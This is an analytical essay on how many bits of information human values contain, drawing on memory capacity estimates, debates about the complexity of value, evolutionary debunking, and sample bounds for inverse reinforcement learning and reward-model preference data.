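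A more serious objection to Turner comes from the history of the brain. Long before animals had a cortex, they had chemical and nervous systems that kept them fed, warm and away from danger, so evolution had already specified many goals. When the newer parts of the brain appeared, evolution could connect them to those older systems through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state. The newer parts learn to predict bodily signals along with everything else. A person's concept of an armed stranger comes to include a pounding heart, which connects the concept to fear without any gene having to specify where the concept is in the brain.

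Turner conceded that he should have discussed this. He still wanted evidence that the connection reaches abstract concepts, and didn't see how it would make love for family much easier to specify. If the objection is right, innate goals are richer than a short list of rewards, but they must still fit within the genome's limits. These goals are also mostly bodily states that humans share with other animals, so whatever makes a person's values distinctive would still come largely from learning.

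### How much anyone can learn

The number of connections in the brain puts an upper limit on how much a person can learn. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) multiplies 10^14 connections by about five bits each to get 50 terabytes, but calls this a vast overestimate because the calculation assumes that any combination of connections would make a working brain.

Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the size of human memory from what people retain. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* praises this method for avoiding guesses about which of the brain's many connections contribute to memory. Landauer's subjects read 180 words a minute and kept about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits a second. A picture-recognition test gave 2.3 bits a second. He used a central value of 2 bits a second and estimated that memory loses about a billionth of its contents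 every second. Gains and losses would balance at 2 billion bits, and a person would hold about 1.4 billion after 70 years. A separate estimate from people's knowledge of words gave half a billion bits. His estimates centre on roughly 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

Zheng and Meister measured how fast people can take in or act on information, not how much they retain. They counted only the possible actions that matter to a task, converted that number to bits, and divided by the time taken. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he takes in nearly 12 bits a second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works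 out at about 18 bits a second.

At ten bits a second, a person who never slept would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits in a century, which is Zheng and Meister's upper limit. Someone awake sixteen hours a day for seventy years would take in half as much, 1.5 × 10^10 bits or about 1.8 gigabytes. That is about fifteen times Landauer's figure, as expected, since people forget most of what passes through their minds.

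*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the rate contested and lists 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, figures that also appear in Zheng and Meister's table. Even at 45 bits a second, a lifetime of waking hours adds up to only about 8 gigabytes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) notes that the rate counts only information that changes the outcome of a task, while much of what makes behaviour complicated may lie in the body, in low-level control of movement or in the surroundings.

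Unconscious learning could also exceed the limit. The senses deliver about a billion bits a second, and if the brain stored one millionth of that, it would learn a hundred times faster than Zheng and Meister allow. They reply with an experiment on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a world where edges lay within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which amounts to only about two bits of information (log₂(180/40)). The experiment shows that a large change in the brain can reflect very little information, but not that all unconscious learning is like that, since a preference for a certain voice or smell doesn't reduce to one simple statistic of the surroundings. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious learning could conceivably exceed the limit, but say that nobody has proposed a convincing way for this to happen.

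*How Complex Are Individual Differences?* reproduces figures from Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), who estimated that knowing a language takes about 1.5 megabytes of information. Their best guess is 750 bits for the basic sounds, 400,000 for which sounds make up which words, and 12 million for what the words mean. The last figure is very uncertain, ranging from about half a million to 40 million bits.

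| What the estimate covers | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's steering subsystem, at 5,000 lines | 400,000 | 50 kilobytes |
| One language (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 12 million | 1.5 megabytes |
| Long-term memory (Landauer) | about 1 billion | 125 megabytes |
| One copy of the genome, uncompressed | 6.2 billion | 775 megabytes |
| 70 waking years at ten bits a second | 15 billion | 1.8 gigabytes |

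The ranking of towns left out the information needed to define the features, and the language estimate helps fill that gap. If an adult knows 40,000 words, 12 million bits is 300 bits per word. Fifty words for things people value, such as friendship, justice and adventure, would then take 15,000 bits, or less than two kilobytes. That is about a page, and Yudkowsky doubted that a page of code could capture such a list. But a definition that short works only for someone who already has the other concepts it relies on. It also captures what speakers normally need to know to use the word, which may not be enough to decide what counts as friendship in a world very unlike ours.

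### How much of it is value information

Landauer's billion bits include facts such as the way to the station, the faces of colleagues and the plots of films. In an older forum discussion about copying human values, two participants tried to separate facts from values, using berries as an example. One proposed that a person's value information about mulberries and blackberries is whatever an observer with a good encyclopedia of berries would still need to predict that person's choices. Those choices include which berry they would put on ice cream, on a cake or on rye bread, which they would rather get as a present, and how many pints of one they would trade for a pint of the other.

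Suppose the girl, now grown up, chooses blackberries in three of those four cases and would trade one berry for the other at a definite rate. Recording her four choices takes four bits, and recording the rate takes perhaps six more. An encyclopedia entry on how the two berries taste, stain and ripen would take thousands of bits, none of which would encode which berry she prefers, so by this count nearly everything she knows about berries is fact.

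Even ten bits may be too many. If she generally likes tart food and dislikes stalks, an observer who knew that could work out her choices from the encyclopedia, and she would have no separate preference about berries. But perhaps she prefers blackberries because she picked them with her brother in the last summer before he died, and her general tastes predict the wrong answer. An observer who already knows her life story needs only a pointer to that summer. Otherwise the observer needs the story too, which may take thousands of bits. How many bits her preference contains therefore depends on whether her life story counts as fact, as it did with the inequality for experience. Whether such an attachment should count as value is a separate question.

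The second participant claimed that choices and surveys already reveal a great deal about what people value, and that machines fail to act on it mostly because they are bad at prediction. The first participant asked for one example of an accurate copy of somebody's values about any two things, including berries, where the person didn't just like one and hate the other, but the second couldn't give one.

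Extending the berry example to all of a person's concepts gives a rough total. Suppose a person has 50,000 concepts and ten bits of unpredictable preference about each. That makes 500,000 bits, or about 60 kilobytes, which is 1/2,000 of Landauer's estimate for memory. Value information could easily be a tiny share of what people learn, so the third premise looks plausible. But 60 kilobytes is also slightly more than the figure for Byrnes's steering subsystem, so learned preferences could add as much information as the drives contain.

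Preferences about combinations could raise the total further. Fifty thousand concepts form 1.25 billion pairs, and even one bit for each pair would exceed Landauer's estimate of how much a person remembers. People therefore can't have learned a separate preference about every pair of things they know. Most of their preferences about combinations must either follow from general rules or not exist until somebody asks.

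### Caring about what one can't comprehend

Memory also limits preferences because people apparently have to be able to consider two outcomes to prefer one to the other, so they seem unable to care about differences they can't comprehend. In a forum discussion about limiting an AI's side effects, one participant called this logically undeniable, at least for people who haven't started to modify their own minds without limit.

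Another participant denied that people care only about what they can comprehend, and argued that people judge a painting or a meal using mental processes they don't understand, usually making up the reasons afterwards. They can also want the most delicious food possible without knowing what it is. The first participant answered that these processes are part of a person's ability to comprehend, so whatever the processes can't register still doesn't matter to that person. Comprehension also doesn't require knowing physics. A caveman knows nothing about atoms, but he understands how his spear behaves well enough to care about it.

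This reply saves the claim by weakening it. If comprehension includes every brain process that can affect a choice, the claim is only that preferences can't contain more information than the brain does. Limited comprehension restricts how complicated a person's rule for ranking futures can be, but even a short rule can rank an unlimited number of them, including futures nobody could picture. Someone who thinks that more happy people are always better prefers a galaxy of 10^40 happy people to the same galaxy with one fewer, without being able to imagine either.

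*What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues from physics that any value relevant to a decision is finite, because a physical being has to represent the outcomes and compare them, and a finite region of space can hold only so much information. By one standard limit, the part of the universe that humans could ever reach can store at most 8.3 × 10^121 bits. (David Manheim also wrote the 2018 essay mentioned earlier.)

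They deal with the objection that some things seem infinitely better than others. Suppose someone prefers any amount of good A to any amount of B, and any amount of B to any amount of C. If the universe has room for at most M units of each, then ordinary finite numbers can represent this preference:

U = N_C + N_B × (M + 1) + N_A × (M + 1)²,

where each N is the number of units of that good. Even M units of both lesser goods then score below a single unit of A. (The preprint prints M² + 1 as the weight for A, which is too small. With M = 1, one B and one C together would score 3, and one A only 2.) Sandberg and Manheim work out that the Milky Way has enough mass for about 3 × 10^45 blueberries. With M that large, the score for a whole galaxy still fits in about 450 bits.

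Physics places almost no practical limit on how much information human preferences can contain. The storage limit for the reachable universe is more than a hundred orders of magnitude above Landauer's estimate for human memory, so the brain's capacity is by far the tighter limit. Sandberg and Manheim's paper bears more directly on the premise that all the information in preferences comes from the genome and experience. It takes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that knowledge exists only if some causal process produced it, and applies it to people's values. A person with a much larger brain could distinguish far more finely between futures, but something would still have to cause them to prefer one future to another.

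## Whether preferences beyond the basic desires are values or noise

Learned preferences could contain as much information as the innate drives if each of 50,000 concepts carries ten bits. In that case, the low-information argument holds only if much of that information is noise, meaning detail that could have been different without leaving anyone worse off. The main reason to think it isn't noise is Yudkowsky's thesis of the *complexity of value*, although he starts from the same evolutionary history as the low-information argument.

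### A thousand desires and no single aim

Natural selection keeps a gene only if it leaves more copies than its rivals. An animal could in principle consciously pursue this one aim. Yudkowsky describes such creatures in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). They would eat because they believed food was necessary for reproduction, and would have no interest in sex with birth control. Women past childbearing would look after their grandchildren until they used more of the family's resources than they contributed, and would then kill themselves. Nobody lives like this, and before the twentieth century nobody even had an explicit concept of what selection maximises.

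Yudkowsky explains this by the order in which reward learning and planning evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences. Squirrels can't work out that fat eaten in autumn will help them breed in spring, so selection favoured animals that found fat rewarding. Rewards for building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and forming alliances accumulated in the same way. When human ancestors began to plan, planning for the rewards they already had required far less redesign than replacing them all with one explicit aim. A single criterion of selection thus produced "a thousand shards of desire", which people pursue whether or not they still lead to children.

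This argument concerns the number of aims, and even a thousand aims can have a fairly short description. The earlier figure of 400,000 bits for Byrnes's steering subsystem, which is well within what the genome can hold, would allow 400 bits for each of a thousand drives. The argument does rule out reproductive success as a much shorter description. It is the only simple rule known to have generated all these desires, but people don't want to maximise it.

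Frankena's list is the other main support for the thesis. Besides the items already mentioned, it includes consciousness, health, knowledge, virtue, achievement, self-expression, freedom and peace, and it ends with "etc." Yudkowsky argues that these items don't reduce to one another. For example, an agent that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom if it had little power. If it were very powerful, it would look for whatever produced the most happiness, and would end up with a huge number of brains set to maximum happiness and no freedom. If that outcome seems bad to people, they value freedom as more than a means to happiness.

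*Contra hard moral anti-realism* defends the opposite view, that values began as rules of thumb that reliably improved people's experience in the long run and only later became ends. Even if this history is correct, it doesn't settle what people want now. Suppose a woman learns that she came to love freedom because free people in her village were happier, and she still refuses a drug that would make her blissful in a cell. Freedom is now an end for her. The reductionist has to claim that she would change her mind if she thought about it long enough.

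Philosophers call these positions monism and pluralism about value. The chapter *Monism and Pluralism about Value* distinguishes this dispute about what is good from the dispute over whether there is one basic moral duty or several. Neither position determines how many bits it takes to describe a person's preferences. The man who cared only about one symphony was a monist, and his preferences took a million bits to describe. The ranking of a pluralist with ten goods and fixed weights takes fewer than 120 bits, if the reader already understands the goods.

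Yudkowsky also compares values with factual knowledge. Natural selection made human ancestors good at finding fruit and recognising poisonous snakes. Their descendants could discover general relativity because the same few principles (prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence) work for all these problems. He thinks that no small set of principles covers values in this way, so an agent that learned to act well in many familiar situations could still fail in an unfamiliar one.

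He expects every short formula to fail partly because compressible strings are rare. He also cites failed attempts, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction of it to better compression of sensory data. But compressible strings are rare only among strings drawn at random, and evolution and learning didn't draw human values at random. Nearly all photographs compress well, for example, even though most possible arrangements of a million pixels are incompressible static.

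### Whether values multiply without limit

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes the stronger claim in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody can list all the criteria that matter to an optimal decision. He defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria that people use consistently to rank options. Someone buying a product may begin with its safety, its beauty and how sustainably it was made. On reflection she will also consider its price, reliability and bulk, the effort of getting it, and whether she wants to support the seller. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she would have to score the product on each, decide how much each matters, and allow for the ways they interact.

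Most of this growth adds facts. The shopper cares about price and bulk because she has other uses for her money and cupboards, and a product's reliability score is a fact about the product. Twenty-four criteria and all 276 pairs of them need 300 weights. At ten bits each, the weights take 3,000 bits, or less than 400 bytes. If a person can keep producing new criteria, she must be applying more general preferences to new facts, as with pairs of concepts.

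Heylighen adds that most values are implicit, so people rely on them without being able to state them. This doesn't show that values contain much information, because even a simple rule can be hard to state. Most cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, though the rule is roughly to steer in the direction the bicycle is falling.

Heylighen's account of how organisms evaluate things is more troublesome for anyone hoping to write a specification. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term *vicarious selectors* for internal mechanisms that take the place of natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before it can kill. Natural selection kept adding such mechanisms, and the later ones tend to deal with more abstract and distant things, as when a person sees a thorn bush and avoids it without having to feel the thorns. According to Heylighen,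 the organism never combines their evaluations into a single utility function.

If he is right, two of these mechanisms may conflict in a situation that no ancestor faced, and there may be no existing rule for which should take priority. Heylighen takes this as evidence that human values are too complex to program. It also supports the low-information argument's claim that preferences leave much of the future undetermined, because many separate evaluations don't rank outcomes until something combines them.

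### Manheim's argument from abundance

David Manheim accepts that modern preferences are complicated, but his explanation implies that much of the complexity is meaningless. His 2018 essay begins with people who had three basic desires, for food, fighting and fornication. While food was scarce, the desire for it determined what they did. Once food is abundant, any ordinary meal satisfies that desire, but people keep looking for something better out of habit. They come to care about differences that have almost nothing to do with nutrition, and accidents determine which ones each person cares about.

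Suppose a man's satisfaction with a meal equals its calories, counted only up to 2,000, plus a taste bonus between 0 and 5 that depends on accidents of his upbringing. If he must choose between 500 calories and 1,500, he takes the larger meal regardless of taste. If he can have 3,000 or 4,000, both count as 2,000, so he chooses by taste alone. When he picks from a menu of a thousand dishes with at least 2,000 calories each, his choice conveys about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), all of them about his taste rather than his hunger.

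Manheim treats the other two desires in the same way. Fighting was once competition for resources, but among people who have enough, it becomes a search for status that means little outside human social life. Sex led to children until birth control and pornography separated the two, after which individual tastes multiplied and people demanded variety. He extends the argument to morality. People once had to protect relatives and friends for their group to survive. That protection is now mostly achieved, so people face dilemmas about how much different lives matter. A rule against hurting others, which once kept exchanges of favours going, has grown into compassion for all humans and for animals.

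One commenter compared this to a radio receiver that locks onto a station automatically. After it finds the best signal, its control system keeps adjusting the tuning slightly around the right frequency, and those adjustments reflect how the control system works more than anything about the broadcast.

Manheim reaches the worrying conclusion that people find more to disagree about as they need less, so greater wealth could make their values diverge. But in the calculation, the hungry man already had his taste bonuses, even though they couldn't affect what he did. Abundance may have revealed many preferences that people always had. If so, the late appearance of these preferences isn't evidence that they are noise.

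The moral cases are also hard to dismiss as noise, because small differences in weight can have enormous effects. Manheim suspects that people's differing concern for dogs, the elderly and criminals comes from one old liking for life, with the finer details set by accident. He also points out that giving animals' lives a very small weight is hugely different from giving them none. Suppose a policy would save one person and kill a million hens. If hens count for nothing, the policy is right. If each hen counts for a hundred-thousandth of a person, it is as bad as killing ten people to save one. Even though that weight may have been set by accident, an optimised future could look entirely different depending on its value.

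### Status, and what hunter-gatherers wanted

One commenter thought that Manheim had misidentified what remains when basic desires are satisfied. The commenter argued that it is mostly the desire to rank above other people, which is as universal as hunger and just as relevant to spreading one's genes. Such desires are hard to satisfy for everyone because only one person can be first.

Manheim replied that sexual tastes and food preferences don't fit this description. He agreed that position matters, but said that accident and history decide what people compete over. The best tennis player, the best player of a video game and the most cited researcher all hold high positions, and any of these contests can absorb unlimited effort. The commenter accepted this but asked why it should count as complexity of value, since it looks like one simple value, status, that people pursue wherever they can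 get it.

The commenter's point weakens Manheim's explanation but strengthens the low-information argument. If a man plays tennis for status, the rules of tennis are facts about how to get status where he lives, and they add no information about his values. In the discussion of *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, one participant lists forum arguments, obscure hobbies and playing the hero in a computer game as possible cases of the same drive in new surroundings. The participant also mentions Jacob Cannell's proposal that status is only a proxy for influence over the future, which would make the list of basic drives shorter still. Another participant disagrees and thinks the genome builds a specific drive for status.

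Manheim's last reply was that people can invent new positions. Someone who ranks 1,352,235,363rd in the world by wealth may be the best left-handed pitcher in the minor leagues. A commenter objected that many small contests are no better than one large one if every winner needs losers. Suppose eight people play eight games. The average position in each game is always 4.5, but if each person cares only about a different game, all eight can be first in the game they care about. Whether everyone's wish for status can be satisfied therefore depends on how differently people weigh the contests, and the accidents that Manheim calls noise would help by making those weights differ.

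Another objection is that the desires for happiness, meaning and validation didn't appear when food became plentiful. Hunter-gatherers also want these things, as people who have talked to them can confirm. The commenter who raised this thought that evolution had produced a set of planning instincts that has changed little since. Manheim agreed that people carry out old adaptations and don't pursue reproductive success as such. But he asked what determines which plan comes next once people have achieved the obvious goals, and thought the answer was badly underspecified.

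The objection shows that three drives are too few. But adding the desires for meaning and validation adds little information if everyone shares them and a compact set of instincts produces them. The objection also leaves Manheim's question about priorities unanswered, since a person can want meaning without having a view on which of a thousand meaningful lives is best.

### Whether an accidental origin makes a preference worthless

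Calling a preference noise suggests that losing it wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky anticipates this view in *Thou Art Godshatter* and says that people find a universe full of efficient replicators dull because they evolved tastes for novelty, complexity and challenge. He responds "So what?" to the fact that evolution produced these tastes blindly, as it did every other human motivation.

Philosophers use *evolutionary debunking arguments* to challenge values on the basis of their evolutionary origin. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that somebody gave him a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief could still be true by luck, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Similarly, if natural selection shaped people's values without regard to moral truth,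 those values may be unjustified.

This requires a moral truth that the values could fail to match. Sharon Street, whom Dale and Saad discuss, avoids the difficulty by holding that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts. Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody thinks table manners are mistaken just because history could have produced different ones. The low-information argument is about what people prefer, and a preference can't be false merely because an accident caused it.

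Even if debunking arguments work, they don't separate basic desires from later ones in the way Manheim needs. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence. Selection obviously favors people who care about their own food and safety, so on their view the basic desires are the most vulnerable to debunking. A more general argument would discredit both hunger and a taste for good wine. Dale and Saad call the status of all such arguments extremely controversial, and some philosophers reject them because they would undermine too many other beliefs as well.

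Arbitrary preferences can still contain a lot of information. If chance alone determined how a man ranks a thousand dishes, his ranking would take thousands of bits to record, far more than a ranking based on a few fixed weights. So if Manheim is right that accidents drive many preferences, a full description of human preferences would be long, and the low-information argument works only if there is a reason to leave out the accidental part.

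Sometimes there is such a reason. If the man gives a different order every week, most of those bits reflect his mood that week rather than lasting preferences. If the order is stable but he would be just as content with another, a specification can leave it out without making him worse off.

But many preferences that start as accidents become important later. A girl born in Wales learns Welsh, though Finnish would have served her just as well if she had learned it from the start. By the earlier estimate for knowing a language, she learns about 12 million bits. If somebody replaced her Welsh with Finnish at forty, she would lose a great deal, because her jokes, her prayers and half her friendships depend on it. So whether a change would leave her worse off depends on when it happens. Manheim gives good reasons to think that many preferences were arbitrary when they formed, but he doesn't show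 that people could exchange them now without loss. Nobody seems to have measured what share of preferences have become important, like the girl's Welsh, rather than staying trivial, like a favourite brand of toothpaste.

### Dai's question about reflection

In 2011 Wei Dai asked why anyone should expect human values to be complex after people had thought about them properly. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, had argued that people do many things they wouldn't endorse, so a lot of what looks like value is mere behaviour. Suppose a person's actual values are those she would endorse in *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which her principles and her judgements about particular cases agree and more thought would change neither. Then the evolutionary story explains where her impulses came from, but she might discard most of them. Yudkowsky writes that his thesis can't be definitively established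 without settling on an account of what makes something valuable, such as reflective equilibrium.

A commenter asked whether Dai would discard boredom, or sympathy for other people. Dai thought it at least plausible. He got bored, and sometimes wished he didn't, but saw no clear reason to turn the feeling into a preference. He disliked the idea of a future in which everyone happily enjoyed the same thing over and over. He traced that dislike to an aversion to things that seem too easy, which probably came from a wish to look like someone who enjoys challenges, and he didn't want to base his values on that. After thinking about sympathy for long enough, he was also unsure why he should keep it.

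Dai then said that "discard" was the wrong word because, in his view, people have to construct preferences from their intuitions and need a reason to include each one. Whether intuitions are included or excluded by default can matter more than anything known about evolution. Suppose a woman has a hundred separate intuitions about what is good, and the weight of each takes ten bits to record. If she keeps every intuition that doesn't conflict with a stronger one, she might end up with ninety, or 900 bits. If she keeps only those for which she can give an independent reason, she might end up with three, or 30 bits. Her intuitions are the same in both cases, and they don't determine which procedure is right.

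The most general reply to Dai came from a commenter who argued that simplicity is rare. Few of the values a creature could have are simple, and an engineer would have to build the creature carefully to give it exactly those. Human brains are full of accidental detail, and expecting it all to have a simple summary, the commenter said, is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is clearly irrelevant, such as the tendency of some people with Tourette's syndrome to curse, or the exact ease with which someone becomes addicted to gambling. He wanted an argument that a substantial part of the rest is relevant, even for people who would reject that detail on reflection. Another commenter doubted that simplicity is rare, since much of mathematics is simple.

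Neither prior settles whether these preferences are values or noise, because any account of a person also has to fit what she does. A simpler account of her values leaves more of her behaviour unexplained, and describing that remainder takes bits too. Reclassifying boredom as mere behaviour moves information from one part of the description to the other without making the whole shorter. The theory of description length makes the same division between structure and remainder, but here the person would have to decide, by reflecting, what belongs in each part.

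A defender of complexity can reply that many values would survive reflection because people judge any change to their values by the values they already have. Someone who loves her children will refuse any change that would make her stop loving them, and someone who wants varied experiences won't choose to become content with one. A commenter pointed out that people can also use their existing beliefs to reject anything that would change them, and that this is hardly a reason to keep those beliefs. But this comparison assumes there is a moral truth that values could fail to match. If there isn't, a value that survives every reconsideration has passed the only test reflective equilibrium provides.

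The larger problem is that people may not all end up with the same values. One commenter noticed that he would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Dai would begin by weakening his own, so the two could end up far apart. The commenter thought this made the idea almost useless for building a safe AI. Dai agreed that people could diverge just by thinking, but concluded that nobody has shown that everyone's values are complex, because someone with a strong intuition that values ought to be simple could end up with simple values without making a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a related worry that if moral truth is defined as whatever an inquiry ends with, the inquiry seems to have too little to constrain it.

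Reflection may also affect some preferences much more than others. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values become more coherent, notes that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their taste in food, although they do systematise their moral values. A commenter on Dai's post thought that reflection could simplify what a person approves of but never what she likes. What tastes good to her depends on fat, salt, temperature, the weather and what she ate earlier in the week, and another commenter expected this to remain true for as long as people have human bodies. If so, much of the complexity that survives reflection would be in tastes, where Manheim expects the most noise. Tastes in food are also comparatively easy to accommodate in a shared future, because people who like different dishes can each eat their own.

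### How much a simple morality leaves unsettled

Utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most well-being, is probably the best-known candidate for a simple set of values. A commenter on Dai's post argued that even this theory has many independent parts, and that changing one of them can produce completely different preferences. A utilitarian has to decide what counts as pleasure, and whether a machine becomes ten times more valuable if it stores a larger number in the register that represents its reward. She also has to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice as much as one, how to compare worlds with infinitely many people, and whether to maximize total or average well-being.

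That last choice takes only one bit to record. Ten billion people whose lives each score 8 have a higher average than ten trillion whose lives each score 5, but their total is only 80 billion, against 50 trillion. The woman with the obedient agent had to decide between populations of these sizes, and that one bit could settle her decision. Other choices might take far more bits, such as a rule for recognising pleasure in any possible physical system.

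Dai replied that this makes every set of values complex, and doesn't show that human values are much more complex than those of an agent that only maximises pleasure. The commenter agreed, and said he was more confident of this point than of Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument. Dai thought that someone who expects to end up a utilitarian might do better to work out the exact theory and program it into an AI than to rely on an indirect method such as coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI works out what people would want on reflection. The commenter objected that in sixty years utilitarians had not produced a theory precise enough to program. Dai answered that they had had little reason to try until recently, and hadn't even identified some of the problems.

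Simple values may not help much unless people also know that they have them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article about the complexity of value imagined a world in which everyone is certain that they want only as much diamond as possible, and thought that even these people wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition. A commenter on Dai's post argued similarly that someone who doesn't know that the right answer is simple can only give an AI her own complicated uncertainty about it. Dai replied that simple values would at least give people a chance of finding the answer within a few decades.

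Dai also asked whether a person with no intuition about one of these choices might reasonably be indifferent. The commenter had assumed that such a person is uncertain, meaning that there is a right answer for her and she could get it wrong. If Dai's suggestion is correct, someone who had reflected as much as she could and still had no view on average versus total well-being would have no preference between the two populations, and an agent could build either without acting against her values.

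## How few dimensions predict human judgements

It's hard to test whether a preference would survive reflection, but researchers can measure how many quantities they need to predict what people choose. Gunnar Zarncke's *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, posted in early 2026, argues that a machine can learn human values only because this number is small. In his view, the evolutionary compression of motivation described earlier lets a tiny genetic change alter one kind of behaviour locally. Zarncke suggests that this lossy compression makes human values inconsistent and may also make them learnable, although people usually assume that inconsistency makes them harder to learn.

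He supports this with a formula for the number of examples a learner needs, and with experiments in which a few directions inside a language model account for much of what annotators prefer.

### How many demonstrations a learner needs

The formula comes from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), which studies how a program can learn a task by watching an expert. Their main example is driving. A driver trades off things like speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane, but can't state exactly how much each matters. Abbeel and Ng assume that every moment of a drive has k features, each a number between 0 and 1, and that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The program is given the features but not the weights. It estimates how much of each feature the expert accumulates on an average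 drive, then searches for a way of driving that accumulates about the same amounts. If it finds one, it will do about as well as the expert whatever the weights are.

They proved that this works with

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Here m is the number of complete drives the program watches, and k is the number of features. The discount factor γ sets how much the future counts, since a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of roughly ten steps, and 0.99 gives roughly a hundred. The program's total reward may fall short of the expert's by at most ε, and δ is the highest acceptable probability that the method fails.

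Zarncke uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, ε(1 − γ) is 0.001. Ten features then require 20/0.000001 × ln(400), or about 1.2 × 10^8 demonstrations. A thousand features require about 2.1 × 10^10, 177 times as many. Zarncke concludes that humanity is doomed if learning complex values takes 20 billion samples, but that the problem may be solvable if values have few dimensions.

The theorem proves that this many demonstrations are enough. It doesn't prove that fewer would fail, although Zarncke calls these numbers necessary. Even for ten features, a person would have to watch a new demonstration every twelve seconds they were awake for seventy years. People learn to predict their friends' choices from far less, presumably because they already share most of the relevant mental mechanisms.

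The tolerance is also much stricter than Zarncke intended. He describes ε = 0.1 as a 10 percent tolerance, but ε is an absolute gap in total reward. When γ is 0.99, the total can reach 100, so a gap of 0.1 is only 0.1 percent of the maximum. A 10 percent tolerance would mean setting ε to 10, which divides both numbers by ten thousand.

A later theorem removes most of the difference between ten features and a thousand. Abbeel and Ng's bound limits the combined error across all features, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. With k features, each estimate must then be √k times more precise, which takes k times as many demonstrations. But because the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the total reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proved a bound without the factor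 of k:

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ),

where ε′ is a third of ε if the other sources of error are negligible. They believed that the same analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Sufficient number of demonstrations (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, gap of 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, gap of 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
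| Syed and Schapire, gap of 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Syed and Schapire, gap of 10 | 10,800 | 19,100 |

Under the later bound, learning from a hundred times as many features requires less than twice as many demonstrations. So the bound gives little reason to think that values must be low-dimensional to be learnable, at least if the learner already knows the features. Whether the learner knows them matters more than how many there are, as it did in the ranking of towns.

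An algorithm can also succeed in this setting without learning the expert's values. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward function. Suppose a driver always leaves a wide gap when another driver wants to merge. The program can copy her without determining whether she is being courteous or protecting her car, because both explanations fit how she drives.

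Zarncke proposes a direct test of how many dimensions human values have. A researcher would ask people to compare pairs of options that bear on their values, then measure how well N answers predict the rest. If values have k dimensions, predictions should improve little after N reaches somewhere between k log k and k², up to a constant factor. For ten dimensions, he expects this to happen at around 150 comparisons. The closest evidence he cites comes from experiments on what people prefer in a chatbot's answers.

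### Directions in preference data

Developers often train chatbots by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. The developers then use these choices to train a *reward model*, usually a language model adapted to score answers. The model converts each answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The weights define a direction in the space of these lists, and the model predicts that annotators will prefer the answer that lies further along that direction.

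Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for several directions at once. They took 550,000 pairs of answers, some labelled by humans and some by GPT models. A smaller model represented each answer as a list of 2,048 numbers, and a larger one used 4,096. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. Principal component analysis then found the direction along which these differences varied most, the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

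The first direction alone predicted preferences about as well as a score trained for the purpose. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, it was right 73.5 percent of the time in the smaller model, against 73.3 percent for the trained score. Some later directions did much better on particular qualities. For humour, the tenth direction was right 96.4 percent of the time and the trained score only 69.0 percent. (These peaks are somewhat flattering, since they are the best results out of a hundred directions on categories that may have had fewer than a hundred examples each.)

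Luo and colleagues then weighted the first hundred directions using five examples of each quality. Average accuracy on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, rose from 71.4 to 90.0 percent in the smaller model. Using more than a hundred directions didn't help much. Zarncke takes the study as evidence that a low-dimensional space captures most of the variation in preferences, while Luo and colleagues concluded that a single score is not enough to represent human preferences. A hundred dimensions is few compared with 2,048, but it is ten times the number Zarncke used for his low-dimensional case.

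It is also unclear how far these dimensions describe preference. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in any pair would not change the directions the analysis finds, apart from a correction for the average. The analysis therefore mostly measures how the answers differ, and the information about what people like comes from the reward model and the later choice of weights. In support of this reading, a hundred random directions, weighted with the same five examples, reached 84.8 percent in the smaller model, almost three quarters of the improvement. They did worse in the larger model, where one kind of random direction scored below the single trained score. So the principal directions help, but the underlying list of numbers already contains much of what the method needs.

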